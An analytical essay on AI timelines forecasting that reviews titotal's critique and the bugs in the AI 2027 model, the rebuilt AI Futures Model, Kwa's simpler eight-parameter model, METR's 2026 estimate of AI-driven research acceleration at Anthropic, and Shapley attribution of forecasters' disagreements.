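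titotal also objected that the model fixed the starting horizon at exactly 15 minutes, although METR's own graph has error bars. This matters much less. Halving the starting horizon adds 4.5 months on the exponential curve and less than one on the superexponential curve. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters accepted that a range would be plausible but thought it would make little difference, and the arithmetic supports them.

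### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

If AI could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks today, it would need about 52 doublings to reach the ten-year threshold. These would take almost 20 years at a steady 4.5 months each, but just under 45 months under the 10% rule. A Reddit user ran the published simulation with this starting point. The median moved to 2035, presumably because the change delayed the exponential runs, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

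The forecasters replied that how easily the horizon doubles should depend on how capable AI is, not on the date, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If the 10% rule is applied backwards this way, the horizon takes about 160 years to grow from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes. The blogger Zvi agreed in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that the test had exposed a fault, and suggested that the acceleration should begin only once horizons are at least minutes long.

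This is a reasonable answer about nanoseconds, but it means two inputs that the code treats as separate should be changed together. A user who thinks METR overestimated the horizon and changes only that number will get a date that is too early.

### Reasons to expect acceleration

The case for the superexponential curve was weak in April 2025. One of the forecasters' arguments was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. They withdrew it after titotal pointed out that this makes recent progress look faster than it was, which if anything counts against acceleration. The forecasters also cited the faster doubling since 2024, but later agreed that this was weak evidence. It could equally reflect a new steady rate or, as METR had noted, a one-time gain from training AI to work on longer tasks.

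The forecasters' main argument was that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks might take less progress than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. Long projects mostly require planning, splitting up the work and noticing mistakes, and these skills carry over between projects better than specialist knowledge does. titotal doubted this, especially for systems that learn from huge numbers of examples, because there are far more tutorials for week-long jobs than for year-long ones. Zvi found the forecasters' claim plausible, arguing that someone who can sustain an effort for a year has solved most of the problems of sustaining it for ten.

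In the December 2025 reply, Lifland put more weight on an argument that METR had also made. The horizon is measured in human time, so an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If such an AI is ever built, the horizon must go from 15 minutes to infinity in a finite time, which exponential growth cannot do.

An AI might be much better than people and still fail more often as tasks get longer. To test this, Lifland imagined human programmers sped up 100 times. Suppose a person has at least a 1.6% chance of completing some enormous task in one attempt. If the sped-up programmers can make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success, their chance of completing it is

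1 − (1 − 0.016)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 80%

So their 80% horizon could be infinite even though each attempt usually fails. But this requires the attempts to be independent, and people often fail at the same task repeatedly for the same reason.

Even if the argument is right, it shows only that growth must become faster than exponential at some point. The horizon could double every 4.5 months until it passes ten years and only then rise sharply, and the exponential dates would still be correct for both thresholds. Lifland thought such a late and sudden change was possible but unlikely. In the May 2025 update he had already let the acceleration start later in some runs. It began immediately in about a quarter of all runs and at some point in around 90%. titotal replied that the recent speed-up could hardly support a curve that was still exponential today.

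Lifland also tested the 10% against his own judgment by estimating how hard various doublings were, without first working out what his answers implied for the curve. Comparing tasks of a few hours with tasks of a few weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. Comparing weeks with years implied 30%. By these estimates, a constant 10% is too high for short tasks and too low for long ones, but the two errors largely offset each other in his forecast. If the rate switches from 7% to 30% at one-month tasks, AI reaches the ten-year threshold in about 39 months, compared with 37 under the original rule. The curve is therefore a fair summary of what Lifland believes, but it isn't evidence that AI will follow it.

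The far end of the curve is harder to believe. Under the 10% rule, the horizon goes from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, before counting any help from AI. Companies could add little computing power, data or staff in that time. But this jump comes after AI has passed both thresholds, so it casts little doubt on the forecast date.

### A bug in the speed-up

The model also speeds up all three curves to represent AI's help with research. At first, algorithms improve about 1.1 times as fast as they would without that help. By the time the Superhuman Coder arrives, they improve 8.5 times as fast in Lifland's version and 5.5 times as fast in Jurkovic's. The model assumes that half of all progress comes from computing power, which AI doesn't speed up, so overall progress in Lifland's version is by then (8.5 + 1)/2, or 4.75, times as fast.

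With Lifland's central values, the superexponential curve roughly halves the wait. Including the four months for speed and cost, it requires about 41 months of progress, which take 21 calendar months in the published code. The exponential curve requires 77 months of progress, which take about 40. With the one-month gap between internal and public systems taken into account, the Superhuman Coder arrives around December 2026 on the superexponential curve and in mid-2028 on the exponential one. The published median of August 2027 lies between these dates, so it depends heavily on the weights Lifland gave the two curves.

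titotal checked the speed-up with a backcast, running the model backwards to see whether it matched the past. In Jurkovic's version, AI research in 2025 was going about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of how much AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress was only 3% to 30%. The model even had algorithms improving more slowly in the past than they would have with no AI help at all, which makes no sense.

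The cause was a coding mistake. Lifland had meant the part of the speed-up above 1 to grow by a constant percentage, but the code applied the growth to the entire speed-up. Halfway to the Superhuman Coder, the speed-up should have been 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. With the correct formula, the 77 months of progress take about 50 months instead of 40. The AI Futures Project found that this fix alone made the model's median nine months later, and paid titotal $500.

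The bug also distorted how well the curves appeared to fit past time horizons. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in mid-2020, had an 80% horizon of about two seconds. Without any speed-up, the superexponential curve (the 10% rule) run backwards reaches two seconds in mid-2019, and the exponential curve (a steady 4.5-month doubling) reaches it in late 2021. The faulty code made past progress too slow, which moved both dates earlier, so the superexponential curve looked worse than it was and the exponential curve looked better.

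After the fix, the superexponential curve fitted the past much better. The forecasters admitted that this was largely luck, as they hadn't run a backcast before publishing. They also argued that a good fit shouldn't count for much, because METR's series is short and noisy and combines three sets of tasks. That is fair, but the backcast was still worth running because it exposed an unnoticed nine-month error in the forecast.

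### The method that Lifland preferred

Lifland gave more weight to a second method, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts by forecasting when AI will match the best human scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. It then extends the time horizon to a lower threshold and adds the months needed to close each remaining gap between test tasks and real work. Lifland's central estimates for the gaps after the time-horizon step totaled 24.5 months, including three for handling large codebases, six for working without ready-made tests and 5.5 for unknown obstacles. Central estimates from professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch totaled about 62 months. Lifland's median from this method was December 2028, and FutureSearch's was 2032.

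Some of these estimates were very rough. Lifland's estimate for working without ready-made tests was 0.8 to 45 months, which he got by multiplying three guessed ranges with help from OpenAI's o3-mini. If the ranges are independent and each covers 80% of the possibilities, the result should be closer to 0.7 to 27 months, with a central value of about four months instead of six.

titotal found a bigger problem at the start of the method. The write-up fitted a logistic curve to past RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would reach the target in 2026. But the code never used that curve. Each forecaster had typed in a range of dates, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The curve's ceiling was also a guess. When titotal let the data determine it, the fit implied that AI had almost stopped improving on RE-Bench, which titotal didn't believe either.

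The forecasters said they had used the curve to inform their dates and had published those dates in the write-up. They accepted that the explanation was unclear, basically agreed that the RE-Bench step had no point, and left that step out of the successor model. Adjusting a fitted curve by judgment is reasonable, but a reader who saw the graph could easily have thought the data had produced the date.

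The same thing happened with a graph that Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander shared online. It showed new AI systems close to a superexponential curve, which they presented as modest support for the forecast. titotal found that the model hadn't produced this curve. The graph's caption gave a rate of 15%, not 10%, and the original version left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fitted the curve badly. The forecasters later found another bug in the curve and apologised. They also noted that the model's typical path was lower in 2025, so plotting that path would have made the new results look like stronger support.

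### Six curves through the same points

titotal's broadest objection was that the data could not choose between very different futures. METR's series had only 11 points, and the time-horizon method had about nine parameters. titotal fitted two curves to the points, each with three parameters, and both fitted very closely. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, when the other had reached only a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, without endorsing any of them.

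| Story | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* curve with the 10% rule and the speed-up | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster pace since 2024 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently, as in the whole series | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

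The forecasters praised this part of the critique, writing that it would have fit well on their own blog. Their simulation includes several curve shapes, but it gives almost half its weight to one superexponential curve and none to a curve that levels off.

Later data have narrowed the choice a little. Faisal's figure for November 2026 is about a working week at 50% success, or roughly eight hours at 80% if METR's fivefold ratio still holds. That is five doublings from 15 minutes in about 20 months. The two fastest stories were therefore too fast, and METR's long-run trend, which implied only about three doublings, was too slow. A ceiling at ten hours is still possible, although growth showed no sign of slowing.

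Without the speed-up, five doublings should take 22.5 months on the model's exponential curve and 18.4 months on its superexponential one. The actual time falls between them. So after more than a year and a half of fast progress, the measurements still don't show which of the model's two main curves is right, even though their dates for Lifland's threshold are three years apart.

### What the corrections changed

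Lifland's median date for a Superhuman Coder, using the time-horizon method, was August 2027 in the original model. The May update moved it to February 2029, and fixing the speed-up moved it to November 2029. The largest single change was a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, which came from another critic, Peter Johnson, and moved the median by 13 months. The probability of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

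The forecast wait had nearly doubled, from 28 months to 55, almost entirely because of fixes to the model. The AI Futures Project called this normal for a young field and emphasised that 30% is still a substantial chance. Both points are fair, but the original 80% range for the median forecaster's inputs did not account for this kind of error, because every run of the simulation contained the same bug.

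Better equations also don't guarantee a more accurate date. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast full research automation during 2027, which is closer to the faulty model's date than to the corrected model's. If that forecast proves right, the bug will have partly offset another error in the model.

### Whether a flawed model is better than none

titotal had no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise, but did object to people making life decisions based on this one. In physics, titotal wrote, a model needs either a strong conceptual justification or a good match with existing data before anyone acts on it, and this one had neither. titotal declined to offer an alternative forecast, and advised people to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty about AI.

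The forecasters replied that people have to make such decisions anyway, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Lifland gave the example of someone considering law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over decades. Ignoring AI because forecasts are unreliable amounts to betting that it will arrive late, while avoiding all long commitments amounts to betting that it might arrive soon. Lifland added that "extreme uncertainty" doesn't resolve the question, because it could mean spreading probability evenly over a thousand years or taking seriously the short timelines of people at AI companies.

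Lifland is right that nobody can avoid the decision, but this doesn't show that the model improves it. An unaided guess of "perhaps a one in three chance by the end of 2027" would have been closer to the corrected model than the original model was. The error also mattered more for some choices than for others. A prospective law student might hesitate at either 30% or 55%, but someone planning to spend their savings before 2028 should care a lot about the difference.

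Publishing the model allowed others to find its errors. The economist Tyler Cowen thought the episode showed that forecasts of AI doom need traditional peer review. Zvi answered that titotal's critique was the peer review, and that most claims about AI's future would fail much sooner under such scrutiny. But titotal had planned to ignore the forecast and examined the code only because *AI 2027* had become so popular, so the bug might have gone unnoticed in a less famous model.

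dynomight thought the mathematics made the forecast look weaker than it was, because it gave critics so many technical details to attack. Showing that the equations are faulty doesn't show that METR's measurements will stop rising. Anyone who accepts that AI with a one-year horizon could automate research should expect this fairly soon unless the trend slows, with or without a simulation.

Nostalgebraist objects that the model persuades only people who already accept its premises. Someone who doubted that AI was about to accelerate its own development would find nothing in the simulation to change their mind, because the acceleration is one of its inputs. The objection is largely true of the 10% rule. Lifland estimated that a reader who rejected the rule but accepted everything else should still give a Superhuman Coder more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. But many sceptics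 also reject other assumptions in the model, including the speed-up from AI research and the idea that a long enough time horizon amounts to automating the job.

The model changed some minds among people who shared its premises. According to Lifland, it was a significant reason Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 before the corrections. Kokotajlo could learn from it because he already believed in the acceleration and needed to work out how soon it would produce a Superhuman Coder. To persuade a sceptic, the forecasters would have needed evidence for the acceleration itself, such as measurements showing that doublings get easier as tasks get longer.

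## The AI Futures Model: tested by simplification and by new measurements

After critics found the faults in the *AI 2027* timelines model, the AI Futures Project rebuilt it and released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The new model is easier to judge than the old one because Kwa built a much simpler version of it within weeks, and in November 2026 METR estimated how much AI is speeding up its own development, which the model predicts.

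### Coding, research taste and self-improvement

The model follows a leading AI company through three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters extend METR's time horizons to the length they think an Automated Coder requires, and use that to estimate how much effective compute the company needs. AI's help with research and superexponential growth in time horizons make the Automated Coder arrive sooner, while slower growth in chips, investment or hiring delays it.

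The second stage is about research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. An Automated Coder lets the company run experiments faster, and better taste makes each experiment more valuable. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which has the taste of the best human researcher and makes all human researchers obsolete. The stage goes quickly if AI already has good taste when coding is automated, and slowly if the company lacks computing power for experiments.

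In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. This stage leads to superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project defines as AI whose lead over the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best people's lead over the median professional. Some simulated runs reach superintelligence within months of the Superhuman AI Researcher. In others, progress stalls until the company gets more chips.

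Much of the difference comes from two opposing effects. Ideas get harder to find as research advances, but AI with better taste gets more out of each experiment. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research would take 20% longer than the last in the median case, but less time than the last in 38% of the runs. The forecasters trust this part of the model less than the first stage, and they describe its conversion of research ability into general ability as very rough.

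### Where the five years came from

With every input at its median, the older time-horizon method gave January 2027 for the Superhuman Coder, and the new model gives December 2031. The forecasters attribute the difference to four changes.

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years later |
| New input values, mostly for time horizons | 1 year later |
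| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year later |
| Software research needs computing power for experiments | 1 year later |

The five-year figure is the difference between the new model's forecast and that of the old model's superexponential version. The difference from the exponential version, which gave September 2028, is just over three years.

The first change includes the repair for diminishing returns in software research and a lower estimate of how much AI helps on the way to full coding automation. In the old model, an AI halfway to the Superhuman Coder in effective compute would provide half of the final speed-up, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. The new model uses a lower estimate for these intermediate systems. About half of the drop comes from fixing the bug that titotal found, and the rest comes from the forecasters' choice of a more cautious method.

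Very little of the five years came from new measurements. The clearest contribution was about 0.6 years from the 80% time horizon, which had grown more slowly than the forecasters expected. Even that figure leaves out the strong result of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 50% success. This fits the forecasters' statement that remodelling changed their views more than data did.

All four changes also made the date later. If each had been equally likely to make it earlier or later, all four would move it in the same direction about one time in eight, so this could be chance. But the largest change lowered how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and METR's later measurement suggests that the model's figure for this speedup was too low.

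### Eight inputs instead of thirty-three

Kwa counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and worried that such a detailed model would be hard to understand and too sensitive to its assumptions. One parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets. According to his February 2026 note for METR, changing it could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo's date had moved by only five years when he switched to an exponential curve, so the effect depends on the values tried and on the other inputs. Kwa thought time horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to settle on the parameter's right value.

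His own model has eight parameters and uses neither time horizon nor research taste. Its main equation gives the growth of software efficiency, S:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Dividing L by 1 − f applies Amdahl's law, so AI that can do half the tasks has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and computing power help, and β determines how quickly further improvements get harder. As effective compute grows, f rises along a logistic curve.

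Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026. The model's median date for 99% automation of AI research was 2032, and most runs had research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. He concluded that simplifying the larger model did not change its results much. He thought any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

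Kwa removed the assumption of superexponential growth, along with the possibility of full automation, and still got 2032. This is good evidence that a forecast in the early 2030s doesn't depend on that assumption, so rejecting the growth curve in the *AI 2027* model isn't enough reason to dismiss the later forecast.

Kwa's model is weaker evidence that 2032 is right. His milestone is the automation of 99% of AI research, while Lifland's December 2031 date is for the automation of coding, so the two models agree less closely than the dates suggest. Kwa also took his structure from the AI Futures Model and describes his input values as educated guesses drawn from other models and "asking around". He spent about 15 hours on the project. Testing the model against past data probably wouldn't help, because it is mainly about the effect of automating AI research, and AI did little of that research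 before 2025.

### Three ways to set one input

By April 2026 the forecasts had moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. METR had revised its time-horizon tests, and new AI systems had continued the faster trend. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which on an exponential curve reduces the time needed to reach any given level by more than a quarter.

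He also lowered the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that shortens the forecast by about another six months. The April move relied much more on measurements than the December one did, but part of it still came from his impression of Claude Opus 4.6.

In August the forecasters added two more ways to estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. They were unhappy with time horizons because nobody knew how long a horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would be. Kokotajlo had written in December that he would prefer to extend a trend in coding uplift if somebody had the data.

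Part of the model combines the work of human programmers and AI agents into total coding labour. The uplift method adjusts this part to match the forecaster's estimates of today's uplift and how quickly it is rising. The model then calculates the level of ability at which AI alone would be worth more than all the human programmers. With time horizons, the forecaster has to guess this threshold directly.

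The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The leading company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on this index. The forecasters extended that relationship and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the forecasters expected this to slow and used a median of fivefold to sevenfold.

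Kokotajlo was struck by how closely the three methods agreed. He found further support in the grading of *AI 2027*, since progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would produce an Automated Coder in mid-2027, or in early 2028 at 60%. He became slightly more confident than the model and moved his date one month earlier.

But Kokotajlo made all these guesses himself, and Lifland had looked at the results of a simplified uplift model before choosing his own uplift inputs, as the AI Futures Project disclosed. The model's structure is another reason for caution, because each method estimates only how much effective compute is enough. The three share almost everything else, including the projected growth of computing power and staff, so they would agree just as well if those shared parts were wrong.

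Suppose each method is typically off by two years. If the errors are independent, the average of the three is typically off by about 1.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by almost 1.9 years, hardly better than a single method.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The next test came from outside the project, when METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) gives the main figures in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR tracked Anthropic's models on an internal index that combines scores from many tests. The models had been gaining about 15 points a year, and from October 2025 they gained about 29 a year, or 1.9 times as many (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR changed its assumptions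 about how hard the test questions were, the estimated ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR concluded that faster growth in training computation couldn't explain the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Other factors had probably mattered more when the acceleration began. METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

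These figures match the 1.7-fold AI-driven speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculated, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. The AI-driven speed-up would be 1.4 if the overall pace had risen only 1.5-fold, or about 1.45 if AI were responsible for half of the extra speed instead of 80%. Under the model, a speed-up of at least 1.7 had less than a 4% chance, but these lower values presumably had a better one. The size of the model's failure therefore depends partly on METR's guess about how much of the extra speed came from AI.

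Speeding up all AI progress 1.7-fold requires software research to speed up by more than that, because part of the progress comes from growth in computing power, which AI research assistants don't provide. The labour behind software research has to increase by even more, because experiments also need chips.

Kwa's equation gives a rough idea of how much more. He assumed that software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold. At those rates, a 1.7-fold overall speed-up requires software research to go about 2.1 times as fast. AI would already have to be doing about 88% of research tasks if α, the exponent on labour, were at the top of Kwa's range, and about 97% if it were in the middle. Kwa had put the share at 25% to 50% in January.

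The same measurement is therefore hard to reconcile with the simpler model too. Kwa removed time horizons but kept the assumption that extra labour helps research only modestly when computing power is scarce. If METR is right, either AI had automated far more of the work than he thought or extra labour is more useful than both models assume. The models' agreement in February couldn't have revealed an error in this assumption, because both models shared it.

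METR's estimate also put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the AI Futures Project had graded progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, with AI's speed-up of research well behind the other measures. A gain that large in three months is unlikely, so the forecasters' earlier estimates of the speed-up were probably too low.

### Keeping only the runs that matched

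Lifland and colleagues then used the failed prediction to make a new forecast. They kept the August equations and input ranges but discarded every simulated run that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, AI typically had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, and the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, only three months away.

They also tried a second filter, keeping only runs in which the AI-driven speed-up was 1.2 in May 2026. This gave later dates, because in runs chosen to match only the November figure, the speed-up had typically grown even faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

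Filtering updates a forecast by starting with a range of possible histories and discarding those that new evidence contradicts. It is a standard method, and it is correct if the model is correct. But here the surviving runs came from a small part of the original ranges. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, fewer than 400 runs in 10,000 would have reached a speed-up of 1.7. Forecasters usually think hardest about the middle of a range, so they may not have examined such extreme combinations of inputs closely.

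The method also leaves confidence in the equations unchanged, although a surprising result should reduce it. If the equations are wrong, every surviving run contains the mistake. Suppose someone was 90% sure of the equations, which gave a result like METR's a 4% chance, and thought the result had a 30% chance if the equations were wrong. After seeing the result, they should be only about 55% sure of the equations.

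The forecasters didn't rely on the filtered model alone. They also extended several trends directly, with these results:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match November | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the uplift that each extra index point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
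| Trend in staff's own estimates of uplift | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

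The simple trends are a useful check because most of them ignore any further acceleration from automation and still give dates of 2027 or 2028. But they aren't independent, because the research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model and much of the other evidence comes from Anthropic or its employees. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of these dates are too early.

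Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He considered it a serious possibility but worried that some people were treating it as the default. He also noted that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can produce very different dates. The filtered model's response to the May figure is an example of this.

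### Where the fault might lie

Lifland and colleagues considered whether different input values or different equations could explain the failed prediction. One of the explanations they considered most likely was the way the model treats coding just before the Automated Coder milestone. They called their analysis highly preliminary.

In the August inputs, Kokotajlo had set the current coding uplift at 2, half the average that Anthropic's employees reported. It is very hard to get a 1.7-fold speed-up of all progress from an uplift of about that size, because coding is only part of research and experiments also need computing power. If METR's November estimate is right, the employees' answers may have been closer to the truth than Kokotajlo assumed. The model would then have failed partly because of an input he had to guess.

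Research taste is another possibility. In August, Halstead noted that the model didn't use it as an indicator of when coding automation would arrive. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research had just suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers, and Halstead took this as a sign that human-level coding might be closer too. Most of the filtered runs that matched METR's estimate also had AI with good taste by September. This doesn't confirm the explanation, because the model may have had few other ways to produce such a large speed-up.

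If an input was too low, the forecasters can correct it and have some reason to trust the new dates. But if the equations understate how much AI labour helps research, correcting the figure for today's uplift might make the model match November's speed-up but still give the wrong rate of progress afterwards. Only a series of measurements over time could distinguish these cases.

### Doubts about the measurements

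Outsiders can check little of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

People who accept the same data can still fit different lines to them. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong fitted METR's data well with a jump at the arrival of Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had rejected a jump alone as the explanation, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration is harder to rule out. If AI accounted for 80% of this smaller increase in slope, the AI-driven speed-up would be about 1.5 instead of 1.7.

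There is also disagreement about the cause of the speed-up. Tadepalli thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely cause. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the report as strong evidence for earlier dates but leaves open which part of AI's help explains the speed-up.

Anthropic and Cotra even differed over whether the company had met its own definition of dramatic acceleration. The definition requires progress to be twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In a stock-market filing that week, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the definition. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already met it, though she had seen only the redacted version.

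In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) criticizes a different measurement, the time horizon. Naam compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI's use in their own work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so it would delay a milestone by about a year and a half at Faisal's doubling time of 3.6 months. But the forecasters had already allowed for part of this gap. In 2025 Lifland set the threshold at ten years on METR's scale to represent real jobs of about six months, a factor of 20. Adding the whole delay to his forecast would count the same problem twice. Kokotajlo's lower threshold of one year allows for a smaller gap.

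Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. Slower growth is a more serious problem than a constant gap, because it adds to the delay with every doubling instead of delaying the milestone once. Four months is short, though, and Naam's comparison doesn't directly test METR's estimate of acceleration. It may be indirect evidence about that estimate, since most of the tests in METR's index also have clear goals and checkable answers, unlike much of the work inside a company.

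METR's time horizons depend on how long people take to complete each task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested what happens when these human times are uncertain, and found the trend more robust than the horizons themselves. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the recent pace.

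The doubling time could still be biased because METR may have used more skilled people to time the longer tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an average programmer. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this. Kokotajlo had raised the same concern in December 2025 but guessed that it made little difference.

### The model against its authors' instincts

In December 2025, Kokotajlo mostly deferred to the model over his intuition, though the two were close on the most likely date. By intuition, he expected events much like those in *AI 2027*, perhaps a year or two later, which would put full coding automation around 2028 or 2029. The model's median with his inputs was late 2029. The two differed more on the chance of a long wait, because he felt that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away.

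He responded by widening the model's forecast in both directions without moving its median. He gave a 9% chance that things would "go crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that human-level AI would still not exist in 2050. This let him give his intuition some weight without claiming to know where the model was wrong.

Another of his judgments has done less well so far. He thought benchmark progress would probably slow within a year or two. Companies had sped it up since 2024 by greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for successful attempts, and he doubted they could keep expanding it so fast. But METR found that progress at Anthropic had accelerated. He could still be right, since the two years run until the end of 2027, but his record doesn't support always trusting his instincts over the model.

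Lifland's adjustments went the other way. The *AI 2027* model gave him December 2028 for the Superhuman Coder, and he moved his own median to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. In December 2025 he wrote that he was glad he had, because 2030 now looked more accurate. It looked more accurate mainly because the rebuilt model gave later dates, not because of events in the world. He then moved the new model's median later too, citing unknown mistakes again. If the November forecast is right, both adjustments made his dates less accurate.

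It is sensible to allow for unknown mistakes, but correcting them won't necessarily make a forecast later. Forecasters often assume it will, because obstacles are easy to overlook and projects usually run late. The mistakes titotal found seemed to confirm this, since they had made the *AI 2027* dates too early, but the error that METR's report exposed went in the opposite direction. Widening the range, as Kokotajlo did, allows for both kinds of mistake.

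Mowshowitz thought forecasters had overlooked what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, that AI was speeding up their work, and he asked why anyone needed METR to confirm it. If METR's estimate is right, people who believed the companies would have been closer to the truth than the model was. But the forecasters had good reasons to discount such statements, because companies benefit from optimism about their products and programmers can misjudge their own speed.

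A more direct test will come by the end of 2027. In half of the filtered runs, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by February 2027, and the forecasters' own estimate is within the year. If 2027 ends without one, and without a deliberate slowdown, the later dates forecast in December 2025 will look better again, as will Kokotajlo's decision to defer to the model.

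## Using a shared model to find what forecasters disagree about

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead all use the AI Futures Model, but in August 2026 their median dates for the Automated Coder spanned more than two years. Since they share the equations, they can check how much of the difference comes from the numbers they entered. Forecasters call a claim a crux if changing one side's mind about it would shrink the disagreement.

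### Swapping inputs

Two forecasters enter their own values in the same model and compare the dates it produces. One of them then replaces a single input with the other's value, reruns the model and notes how much the gap between the dates shrinks. They restore the original value and repeat this for each of the other inputs. The input that shrinks the gap most is the best candidate for the crux of their disagreement.

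In the gap-and-rate model, the wait is the gap (the orders of magnitude of effective compute that AI still needs) divided by the rate (the orders of magnitude gained each year). Suppose Anna enters a gap of 12 and a rate of 0.5, and gets 24 years, while Ben enters a gap of 8 and a rate of 1.0, and gets 8 years. Their forecasts differ by 16 years.

If Anna adopts only Ben's gap, her wait falls by 8 years. If she adopts only his rate, it falls by 12. Those reductions add up to 20 years, more than the total difference between their waits. If Ben instead adopts Anna's inputs one at a time, her gap adds 4 years to his wait and her rate adds 8, for a total of 12, which is less than that difference. The totals don't match because the effect of each input depends on the other. For example, the four extra orders of magnitude in Anna's gap take 8 years at her rate but 4 years at Ben's.

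Anna could instead swap one input, leave it swapped, and then swap the other. The two steps add up to 16 years, but the size of each depends on which input she swaps first.

| | Years due to the gap | Years due to the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gap swapped first | 8 | 8 |
| Rate swapped first | 4 | 12 |
| Average | 6 | 10 |

Averaging over all possible orders removes the arbitrary choice. This is Shapley attribution, named after Lloyd Shapley, who devised it in 1953 to divide a joint profit among partners. With n inputs, the contribution of input i is

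φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

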